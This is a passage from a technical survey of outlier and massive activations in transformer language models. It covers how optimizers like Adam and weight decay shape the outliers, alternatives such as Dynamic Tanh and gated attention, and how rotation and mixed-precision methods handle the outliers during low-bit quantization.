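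| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |

Clipping activations at 100 made the standard model's training diverge, and clipping at 1,000 caused frequent spikes in the loss. With gated attention, the model trained successfully even with clipping at 10, though its loss rose by 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity. Most of the instability therefore came from interfering with attention, as Qiu and colleagues also conclude. The outlier dimensions that remain under gated attention seem to help only slightly.

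Clipping and sandwich normalization limit activations differently, so their results don't conflict. Clipping caps the running sum, and a value above the cap passes no gradient back to earlier layers. Sandwich normalization limits what each block adds to the sum, but it leaves the sum free to grow and lets gradients pass back. The divergence when clipping at 100 shows that clipping is a bad way to remove outliers from a standard model, but it doesn't show that every model needs them.

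Learned scales give more direct evidence for rescaling. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each channel by a learned number before normalization, so a channel could be large during normalization without having a large value in the hidden state. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640. In one channel the scale reached 7.19, while the gain after normalization was 0.06. The scale enlarged this channel for normalization, and the gain then almost removed it from the block's input, which makes sense if the channel mainly served to shrink the others.

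Gates after normalization do the rescaling explicitly. A small network computes a number between 0 and 1 for each channel of the normalized vector, and the model multiplies the channel by that number. Adding these gates reduced the largest activation further and gave a slightly lower loss. In a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters, they raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

In the conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu calls outliers "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". The experiments support the narrower claim that rescaling helps and that standard transformers use outliers to do it. Models with explicit gates had smaller outliers and did at least as well. The linear-attention model still had outlier dimensions but no massive activations, and its loss was lower than the standard model's.

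### Conflicting results with Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh should be a good test of the rescaling account, because it replaces normalization with a function that treats each channel separately. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) defines it as

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is one learned number and γ and β have a learned value for each channel. A huge activation saturates the tanh in its own channel and leaves the others alone. It can no longer shrink them, so a model that depends on this effect should perform worse.

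Shangwen Sun and colleagues found no such loss. Their Dynamic Tanh model had a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model, and its sink ratio was even higher, at 61%. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, report that Dynamic Tanh raised the loss by 0.259, but the losses they list for the two models differ by 0.252. The larger figure matches a comparison with their gated-attention model. Both figures correspond to a rise in perplexity of almost 30%.

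| | Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Stated training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Peak learning rate, standard model | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Peak learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Largest activation, standard model | 3,818 | 6,000 |
| Largest activation, Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 73 |
| Effect of Dynamic Tanh | Perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0 | Loss from 1.964 to 2.216 |

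The most important difference between the two studies is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate 14 times as high as Shangwen Sun and colleagues did. Their Dynamic Tanh model diverged at that rate and converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried, so they compared it with a standard model trained at about nine times that rate. Shangwen Sun and colleagues used the same low rate for both models.

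In the seven-billion-parameter set-up, doubling the standard model's learning rate improved perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0, and doubling it again worsened perplexity to 10.2. An alternative that works only at low learning rates would therefore be at little disadvantage in this set-up, but the disadvantage could be much larger where the standard model benefits from a high rate.

The length of training may also matter. Shangwen Sun and colleagues state a budget of 100 billion tokens, but the schedule they list, 5,000 steps of two million tokens each, comes to 10 billion. If the schedule is correct, their comparison covers a much earlier stage of training than Qiu and colleagues' does.

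In a third experiment, Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Dynamic Tanh, which reduced its largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and lowered its average accuracy only slightly, from 50.3% to 49.9%. They had to tune the size of the initial weights, since other choices gave drastically worse results. *Transformers without Normalization* also warns that the usual starting value of α, 0.5, is not generally sufficient for language models. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, who co-wrote that paper, worked with Shangwen Sun on the seven-billion-parameter models, so Sun's team may have had a better starting configuration. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but not over α or the initial weights.

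Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because explicit rescaling recovered much of it. With gated attention, Qiu and colleagues could train the Dynamic Tanh model at a learning rate of 0.002, and its loss fell to 2.041. Adding gates after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss to 1.969 at the same learning rate. This 0.072 improvement is 12 times what the same kind of gate achieved in a model with RMSNorm. The gates seem to supply something that RMSNorm already provides and Dynamic Tanh lacks.

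Dynamic Tanh may also be hard to train because it saturates. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* that its learned α doesn't adapt to each input, so large values can push the tanh into its flat part. At αx = 3, the slope is 1% of its value at zero, so very little gradient passes through. Gates could help indirectly by keeping the hidden state smaller.

Training Qiu and colleagues' standard model at a learning rate of 0.0005 would separate these explanations from the effect of the learning rate. If its loss also rose to about 2.2, slow training would explain the gap, but if it stayed near 1.96, the gap would come from Dynamic Tanh itself.

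## How training produces outliers

Nothing in a transformer's design obviously gives single channels a special role, because rotating the hidden states and the weights together leaves the model's function unchanged. If a rotation R turns each hidden state h into Rh, replacing every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ cancels the rotation:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to rotate trained Llama 2 models, which removes the outliers from the hidden state without changing the output.

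A model with a huge value in one channel therefore has the same training loss as a rotated copy with that value spread over thousands of channels. Random Gaussian starting weights don't favour any channel either. Yet training reliably concentrates the value in one channel, so some part of the training process must depend on the channel axes.

### Ruling out the architecture and the arithmetic

Elhage and colleagues looked for that part in their 200-million-parameter model, which has 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 channels exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

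They first suspected LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-channel gains depend on the axes. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. He and colleagues later removed the gain altogether and got the highest kurtosis of any normalization they compared.

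The second possible cause was rounding. Floating-point arithmetic loses accuracy when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping its large features in channels of their own. If so, rotating a trained model should increase its loss, but the loss barely changed. This test covers only the finished model, and rounding could still affect the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks.

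In the "shared rotation" model, every block reads the hidden state through the same rotation and writes back through its inverse, so all the blocks' weights share one set of axes, which differs from the hidden state's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so the blocks share no axes.

| Model | Kurtosis of the hidden state | Kurtosis of the rotated vector that enters the feed-forward block |
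|---|---|---|
| Standard | Far above 3 | No rotation |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the standard model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The outliers line up with the axes in which the model stores its weights. They also depend on many layers sharing those axes, since the effect is weak when each layer has its own. All three models reached the same loss to within noise, so a transformer can learn equally well without outliers in single channels.

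Elhage and colleagues concluded that the likely cause of the outliers was Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. They reached this conclusion by elimination, since Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the coordinate axes. They did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that a mechanism they had not identified might contribute.

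### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from the weights. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, gives the update for AdamW, the most common variant, as follows, leaving out a correction for the first steps:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
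w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight decay λ shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that Adam's squared gradient breaks the rotational symmetry, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Gradient descent moves them along (3, 1) regardless of the axes. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so it moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that the gradient lay along the first one, Adam would follow the gradient exactly.

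Singh compared optimizers on attention heads. A head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both in the same way gives a second model that computes the same function. Gradient descent kept the two models equivalent throughout training. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their query-key products ended up 56% apart. A version of Adam with one scale for all the weights kept them equivalent, so the divergence comes from using a separate scale for each weight, not from adaptive scaling in general.

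Dependence on the axes allows outliers to line up with channels, but it doesn't explain why any channel grows so large. One possible reason is that Adam can make a weight grow rapidly even when its gradient is tiny, as long as the gradient is consistent. If a weight's gradient is always 0.0001, then m and √v are both 0.0001, and Adam moves the weight by the full learning rate at every step. If another weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the gradients nearly cancel in m, and with the usual β₁ of 0.9 the weight moves back and forth by about 5% of the learning rate.

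This works only if the steady gradient has its own coordinate. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees would mix the noisy gradient into both coordinates and make growth along the steady direction about 7,000 times slower. Under Adam, steady changes therefore grow faster when they line up with single weights, such as the weights that add to one channel.

McClendon and colleagues measured this amplification in Pythia. They estimated how fast gradients grow the weights feeding the largest channels and compared that rate with the model's weight decay of 0.01. With raw gradients, the rate was about 0.0001, too low to offset the decay. After Adam's scaling, it exceeded the decay for the largest channels but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

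Renumbering the channels or flipping their signs doesn't change how Adam behaves, so which channels become outliers should depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, those channels were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

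### Training with other optimizers

A direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In 12-million-parameter models trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. Both models reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All the models below use RMSNorm with a single gain and a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator. The extra 1 works like the learned sink in GPT-OSS, except that it is fixed.

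| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis across channels | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squared gradients | 27.4 | 71 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum, trained eight times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum, trained eight times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

The OrthoAdam optimizer multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. It keeps most of Adam's training speed, so slow training can't explain its low activation kurtosis, though it might explain SGD's.

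But changing the optimizer was not enough. When Kaul and colleagues gave the normalization a gain for each channel, kurtosis rose to 381 even with OrthoAdam. This is compatible with the earlier elimination experiment, which showed that outliers can form without these gains but did not show that the gains are harmless. Either Adam or the gains can make the channels differ from other directions in activation space.

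Kurtosis also rose to 323 when they restored the standard softmax and kept the single gain. This is harder to explain, because nothing in that architecture distinguishes one channel from another. If OrthoAdam's rotations were fully random, even a huge attention sink should be spread over all the channels. One possible reason is that the rotations can't be fully random in practice. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has 2.4 million entries, and a general rotation of those entries would take more than five trillion numbers to store.

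In longer runs with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam cut kurtosis in a 60-million-parameter GPT-2 from 78 to 11 at tokens after the first, but only from 314 to 261 at the first token. In a 130-million-parameter Llama-type model, it didn't change kurtosis at the first token or at later ones. Adding the modified softmax reduced kurtosis to between 4 and 8 in both models.

He and colleagues reduced outliers with SOAP, an optimizer that also runs Adam in rotated axes but derives those axes from the gradients and updates them during training. They trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens. The table gives their version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1 and cannot be compared with the values above.

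| Optimizer | Standard pre-norm | Gated attention | Without standard normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, learning rate 0.0004 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001, larger ε | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP, learning rate 0.001 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

Raising Adam's ε makes the denominators of different weights more alike, so Adam adapts less to each weight. This reduced kurtosis in all three designs. SOAP reduced it much further in two of them but did no better than the larger ε with gated attention. SOAP also gave the lowest perplexity in every design.

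The last design removes the usual normalization, scales down each block's output, and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. It had far fewer outliers than the pre-norm model, even under AdamW. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm and Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update. The design also kept kurtosis below 10 in a seven-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW on only six billion tokens, compared with more than 600 for pre-norm at a similar loss.

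The longest test is *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (Park and colleagues, 2025). According to McClendon and colleagues, Park's team replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid a privileged basis, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens without the usual outliers. A run this long makes it unlikely that outliers simply appear later under other optimizers.

Giving up Adam's axes may still make training worse. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which Adam trained transformers less well after the axes it uses for scaling were rotated. Not every optimizer that avoids outliers has this problem, because SOAP picks useful axes instead of random ones. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that choosing axes from the gradients can make adaptive methods insensitive to rotations of the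 data, and extends the analysis to SOAP.

Some developers of large models no longer use Adam for most weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Adam rescales the update to each weight, whereas Muon rescales the singular directions of a weight matrix's averaged gradient, which Singh proves respects rotations. But *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases. Embeddings feed directly into the hidden state, so these models could still have a privileged basis. Comparing kurtosis in a model trained entirely with Muon and one that uses Adam for the embeddings would show how much the embedding optimizer matters.

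### Alignment with channels and overall size

An optimizer whose updates don't depend on the coordinate axes could still produce enormous hidden states, with the large magnitude spread over all the channels. Low kurtosis doesn't rule this out, because a rotation can lower kurtosis without changing a vector's length.

Kaul and colleagues' largest activations suggest that some of OrthoAdam's improvement comes from spreading large values across channels without shortening the hidden states. Adam's largest activation was 432, and spreading it randomly over 768 channels would leave a largest value of about 50. OrthoAdam's largest value was 44, so its hidden states may have been nearly as long as Adam's. SGD with momentum had a largest value of 18, which suggests that its hidden states were shorter.

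In Kaul and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the largest first-token activation in the hidden states from 56,798 to 182. Rotation alone would have left it at about 4,500. They didn't test the two changes separately at this size, so the softmax may account for much of the reduction.

He and colleagues derive an identity that helps separate alignment from the other causes of outliers. Take n tokens and d channels, and scale the activations so that their mean square is 1. If K is their version of kurtosis, then

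n²d · K + S = P

where S adds up, over all pairs of different channels, the square of (sum over tokens t of h(t, j) · h(t, k)), and P adds up the squared dot product of every pair of tokens' hidden states. Rotation can change K and S, but it can't change P, because dot products between tokens don't depend on the axes.

If every token has the same hidden state, P takes the value n²d². The model can reach that value with a single nonzero channel, which gives K = d, or with equally large channels, which give K = 1. Similar hidden states therefore make high kurtosis possible, but whether it occurs depends on how those states align with the channel axes. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the layer where tokens were most similar. Their average similarity peaked above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

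Ordinary features line up with channels much less strongly than the outliers do. De Varda and colleagues found that a fitted rotation did much better than the models' own channels, both for a set of target features and for matches between models. Adam makes the channels special, but most features still don't have their own channel.

### Gradients at the sink token

Massive activations are absent before training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter one. In most middle layers, the ratio rose roughly logarithmically throughout training, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. A five-parameter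 formula fits these curves closely (average R² of 0.984) but doesn't explain why the ratio changes this way.

The growth is puzzling because, once massive activations dominate a token, doubling them hardly changes the normalized vector that the next block receives. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) therefore examines the backward pass, which carries gradients from the loss back through the network.

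There, a head's attention weights determine how much gradient each value vector receives:

gradient at v(s) = sum over t ≥ s of weight(t, s) · g(t)

where g(t) is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give half of their attention to the first token. If their gradients are identical, the first token's value vector receives 500 times the gradient of a single token. If they are independent and equally large, it receives about 16 times as much. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In models they trained and in published Llama, Qwen and GLM models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

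RMSNorm reduces this gradient when the token's hidden state is large. If x is the hidden state, y is its normalized version and γ contains the gains, then

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ (largest |γ| / rms(x)) · ‖gradient at y‖

where rms(x) is the root mean square of x. The reason is that normalization removes the overall scale, so a fixed change to x matters only a tenth as much when x is ten times as large. If massive activations make the first token of LLaMA2-7B about 90 times as long as it would be without them, they lower the bound by the same factor, roughly enough to offset a strong gradient sink.

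McClendon and colleagues checked this relation by removing large channels one at a time from a model with 51 million parameters. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever channel they removed. Removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%. So the damping depends on the size of the whole token, and would work equally well if that size were spread over all the channels.

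To test whether gradient sinks cause massive activations, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification called V-scale. It multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned number. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so V-scale weakens the gradients that reach them while leaving those of large value vectors almost unchanged. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average of the other early tokens to 5.6 times. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's hidden states became much smaller.

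V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, which could have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that modified only the gradients and left the forward pass unchanged. The control had a similar effect, which is good evidence that gradients at the sink help determine how large massive activations become.

The control doesn't show why they do. Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations grow in response to the gradient pressure and relieve it. But the gradients passing through the sink's value vector might simply make the activations grow, in which case weakening those gradients would slow growth even if the damping had no benefit. Restoring the gradients on the value path and damping them in the normalization instead would help distinguish these explanations.

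### Weight decay and the limit on growth

The gradient-sink bound gives a size large enough to damp the gradients, but it doesn't explain why growth would stop there. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay limits the growth. They continued training their 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined.

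The size of the peak follows from a simple balance. Let a be the size of the massive activation, and assume it is proportional to the length of the weights that produce it. Decay then pulls it down in proportion to λa. If Adam's push weakens as c/a, growth stops when

c/a = λa, so a = √(c/λ)

The formula predicts that the peak scales as λ to the power −0.5, so quadrupling the weight decay λ should halve the peak. When McClendon and colleagues varied the decay, the exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the prediction. They inferred the c/a push from this scaling, so the match doesn't confirm the push independently. But the push also implies that the weights grow with the square root of time before the peak, and direct measurements showed this.

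Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the training settings of their seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training run | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: weight decay 0.1, learning rate 0.0003, β₂ of 0.95 | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 2,723 |
| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
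| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Two-layer GELU feed-forward blocks instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 637 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation. The balance formula has no finite peak at λ = 0, so 12,275 is probably just the size the activation had reached when training ended. Perplexity got slightly worse, and the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46% to 34%.

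The architecture also affects how large the activations become. GELU blocks produced activations almost as large as SwiGLU blocks did, although only SwiGLU multiplies two dot products together. With linear or attention blocks, the activations built up gradually over several layers and stayed much smaller, but these models also predicted text less well.

Training on twice as many tokens halved the largest activation, which fits the rise and later decline that McClendon and colleagues observed. The decline is still unexplained. In their model, the length of the weights that produce the massive activation grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation shrank. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and the balance between Adam and weight decay can't account for that drop.

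## Why outliers break quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers in few bits, which saves memory and lets hardware multiply them faster. Weights are easier to quantize than activations because they are fairly even in size and stay fixed after training, so software can round them carefully in advance. Activations change with every text and contain the outliers. Quantizing only the weights saves memory, but fast low-precision arithmetic needs the activations in few bits too. Labels such as W4A4KV4 give the number of bits for the weights, the activations, and the keys and values that a model keeps for earlier tokens.

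### One scale for many values

The simplest method divides every value by a step size and rounds to the nearest integer. With b bits, the largest magnitude sets the step:

step = max |x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest value is 2,622, the step is about 20.6, so every value below 10.3 rounds to zero, including the ordinary activations near 0.2. If the largest value were 1, the step would be 0.008 and rounding would change an activation of 0.2 by at most 2%. With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7 and the step grows to 375. Even the fifth-largest activation in the LLaMA2-7B example, 157, would round to zero.

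Using more scales limits the damage. A separate scale for each token confines a massive activation to its own token. It does not help with an outlier dimension, because every token has a large value in that channel. A separate scale for each channel would help, but it doesn't fit the way hardware multiplies matrices. The product of activations X and weights W is

Y(t, k) = sum over channels j of X(t, j) · W(j, k)

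A scale that depends only on the token t or the output k can be factored out of the sum over channels j, so the hardware can add up integers and rescale the total once. If the scale depends on j, it has to be applied to each term before adding.

Most systems quantize the inputs to the weight matrices and leave the running sum in 16 bits. RMSNorm produces many of these inputs and reduces the activation of 2,622 to about 55. But it shrinks the token's other activations by the same factor, so rounding still erases them.

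The down-projection in a feed-forward block has no normalization directly before it. In *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) found down-projection inputs above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers of LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear and disappear.

### Keeping a few channels in 16 bits

In LLM.int8(), Dettmers and colleagues keep any channel that reaches a magnitude of 6 in 16 bits and quantize the rest to 8 bits. The sum over channels splits into two parts, so the model can compute each part at its own precision and add the results. They compared this method with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic by measuring perplexity on web text:

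| Method | 125M parameters | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, one scale per token and per output | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts worse than the model half its size. Giving each token its own scale recovers less than half of the lost prediction quality, as expected if the outliers sit in the same channels at nearly every token. LLM.int8() moves those channels to 16 bits and recovers all of it. In OPT models with up to 175 billion parameters, LLM.int8() also matched 16-bit accuracy on four tasks, while the per-token method fell to chance.

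Another result in the same experiment suggests that the outliers mostly have one sign. Fitting the 8-bit grid to the range between the smallest and largest values, instead of centring it on zero, lowered the 13B model's perplexity from 16.48 to 13.47. A centred grid wastes nearly half its levels if the large values are all positive. This adjustment made no difference once the outlier channels were kept in 16 bits.

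The outlier channels make up only about 0.1% of the total, so the method still nearly halves memory use. But finding these channels at run time and performing two kinds of multiplication takes extra time, which can make models below 6.7 billion parameters slower than they are in 16 bits.

### Moving scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, published in 2023, avoids mixed precision by dividing each activation channel j by a number s(j) and multiplying the matching weights by the same number. The product stays the same. The formula for s(j) is

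s(j) = max |X(j)|^α / max |W(j)|^(1−α)

where the maxima run over all the activations and all the weights of channel j. At the usual α of 0.5, the largest activation and the largest weight of the channel both become the square root of their product.

Suppose activations reach 60 in an outlier dimension and 4 in an ordinary channel, and the largest weight in each is 0.6. The outlier dimension's s is 10, which lowers its largest activation to 6 and raises its largest weight to 6. In the ordinary channel, both become about 1.55. The ratio between the two channels' activations falls from 15 to about 3.9, but the ratio between their weights rises from 1 to about 3.9. Eight bits can cover both ranges. Czakó and colleagues found that at 4 bits, the wider spread of the weights cancels much of the benefit. In some layers of LLaMA2-7B, the error was larger than with no scaling.

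The method suits outlier dimensions better than massive activations because s(j) is the same for every token. If a channel reaches 1,500 at one token, s(j) is 50, and the method also divides the channel by 50 at all the other tokens, where its values were probably of ordinary size. Quantization is then likely to round those values to zero.

### Hadamard rotation

QuaRot spreads each outlier over all the channels. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the hidden state by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, scaled by 1/√d to preserve length, so each rotated entry is a signed sum of all d channels divided by √d. They first move the normalization gains into the neighbouring weights, which lets them build the rotation into the weights in advance.

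In a layer with 4,096 channels, √d is 64. Suppose one channel has the value 60 and the others are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Without rotation, the 4-bit step is 8.6 and nearly all the ordinary channels round to zero. Rotation spreads the 60 across all the channels, adding about 0.94 or −0.94 to each. The largest entry is then around 4.5, which gives a step of about 0.6 and a typical rounding error of 0.2, so most of the information in the ordinary channels survives.

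Rotation turns a massive activation of 2,622 into about 41 or −41 in every channel. The ordinary values near 0.2 are added to this, and the 4-bit step is 5.9, so rounding still erases them. With 8 bits the step would be 0.32, and some of the ordinary content would survive in coarse form. A rotation over d channels can divide an outlier by at most √d, which is enough for most outlier dimensions but not for a value 13,000 times the median.

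Quantizing weights, activations and cached keys and values to 4 bits with QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-70B by at most 0.47 and kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. Quantizing to 6 or 8 bits caused no measurable loss, even with simple rounding.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured what rotation does to the inputs of five models. They use the crest factor, which is a token's largest magnitude divided by its root mean square. If rounding errors are spread evenly over one step, the 4-bit error as a share of the squared length is

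relative error ≈ (crest factor)² / (12 · 7²)

Before rotation, average crest factors ranged from 7.5 to 47. In the down-projection inputs, 93% to 98% of the values rounded to zero. After a full rotation, crest factors fell to between 3.5 and 3.9, close to those of a Gaussian vector. The formula then predicts an error between 2.1% and 2.6%, which matches the measured range.

Rotating the down-projection input takes extra work while the model runs, because the nonlinearity before it acts on each channel separately and blocks the rotation from passing through. Some software saves time by rotating small blocks of channels, but this keeps each outlier inside its block. Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, prove that the largest entry after rotating blocks of b channels is at most

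max over blocks of (sum of |x| in the block) / √b

Rotating within blocks shrinks an outlier of 60 with nothing else in its block to 0.94 if the block has 4,096 channels, but only to 15 if it has 16. Reordering the channels in advance, so that no block contains too many large values, makes small blocks more effective. For Llama3 1B in 4-bit integers with blocks of 16, it raised the share of the full rotation's benefit that block rotation achieves from 46% to 90%.

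Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the problem can arise by accident. QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix for the 9,728-wide down-projection input of Qwen3-4B, and the obvious workaround is to rotate it in 19 blocks of 512. This left a crest factor of 7.0. A full-width rotation lowered it to 3.85 and reduced the accuracy drop on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 11.2 points to 6.0.

Newer methods choose the rotation by optimization. *ConQuR* (2026) tries to find a rotation that makes all entries of a normalized vector equal in magnitude, and reports lower rounding error than with Hadamard matrices and several earlier learned rotations. Other methods combine rotation with mixed precision. According to *PLoQ* (2026), the earlier method ResQ keeps an eighth of the directions at 8 bits. PLoQ adds directions chosen for each prompt.

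### Tokens with massive activations

Engineers noticed early on that random Hadamard matrices worked much better than general random rotations at 4 bits, although both remove outliers. Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, traced the difference to the few tokens with massive activations. They kept those tokens in 16 bits and quantized all the others to 4. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with W4A4KV4:

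| Model | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation | Random, massive tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

Fewer than one token in a thousand accounts for the whole gap between the two kinds of rotation. With 8-bit activations, the two performed equally well from the start.

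The normalized first token of LLaMA2-7B has two large entries, 55.1 and −32.5, and the others are near zero. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding reproduces the two large entries with an error of only 0.03% of the vector's squared length. A Hadamard rotation produces a vector whose entries have just two magnitudes, 1.37 and 0.35, which also fit the 4-bit grid well and give an error of about 0.07%. A general random rotation produces 4,096 different values that look Gaussian, and rounding them gives an error of about 2.5%.

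A 2.5% error is normal for an ordinary token but may do more harm at a sink token. The sink's value vectors are unusually small, so even moderate noise could change them a lot, and many heads would then pass that noise on to every later token.

This example also explains a disagreement about Hadamard matrices. Xiang and Zhang found that they slightly reduce the error at tokens with massive activations, while Czakó and colleagues found that they increase it in the affected down-projections of LLaMA2-7B. Both results are possible because, when a rotated vector has only a few distinct magnitudes, its error depends on where those magnitudes fall between the quantization steps. Czakó and colleagues got the lowest error by scaling the channels before rotating them, though they tested only one model and 128 tokens of text.

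DFRot keeps all tokens in 4 bits and searches for a better rotation, giving extra weight to errors at tokens with massive activations. This lowered the perplexity of LLaMA3-70B by almost one point.

*PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes massive activations from the text. If the input to LLaMA2-7B begins with a full stop, a newline and the beginning-of-text token, the massive activations stay in this prefix and the text after it has none. The prefix is the same for every text, so the model can process it once in full precision and store its keys and values.

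| Down-projection input, layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B | Largest value | Error in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Above 1,500 | 54.63 |
| Hadamard rotation | About 15 | 7.88 |
| Rotation and stored prefix | About 0.07 | 0.04 |

The drop from 1,500 to 15 is roughly what the √d rule predicts for an input with 11,008 channels. Without the prefix, 2 of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the error. That figure is for the layer where massive activations first appear, and the share is probably lower in other layers. On Llama-3-8B with W4A4KV4, PrefixQuant scored about three points higher on average than SpinQuant, a method with learned rotations. Some of that gain may come from PrefixQuant's additional fine-tuning.

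Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseQuant*, also connect the error to the layers where massive activations appear and disappear. They compare the length of each layer's update with the length of the hidden state it joins:

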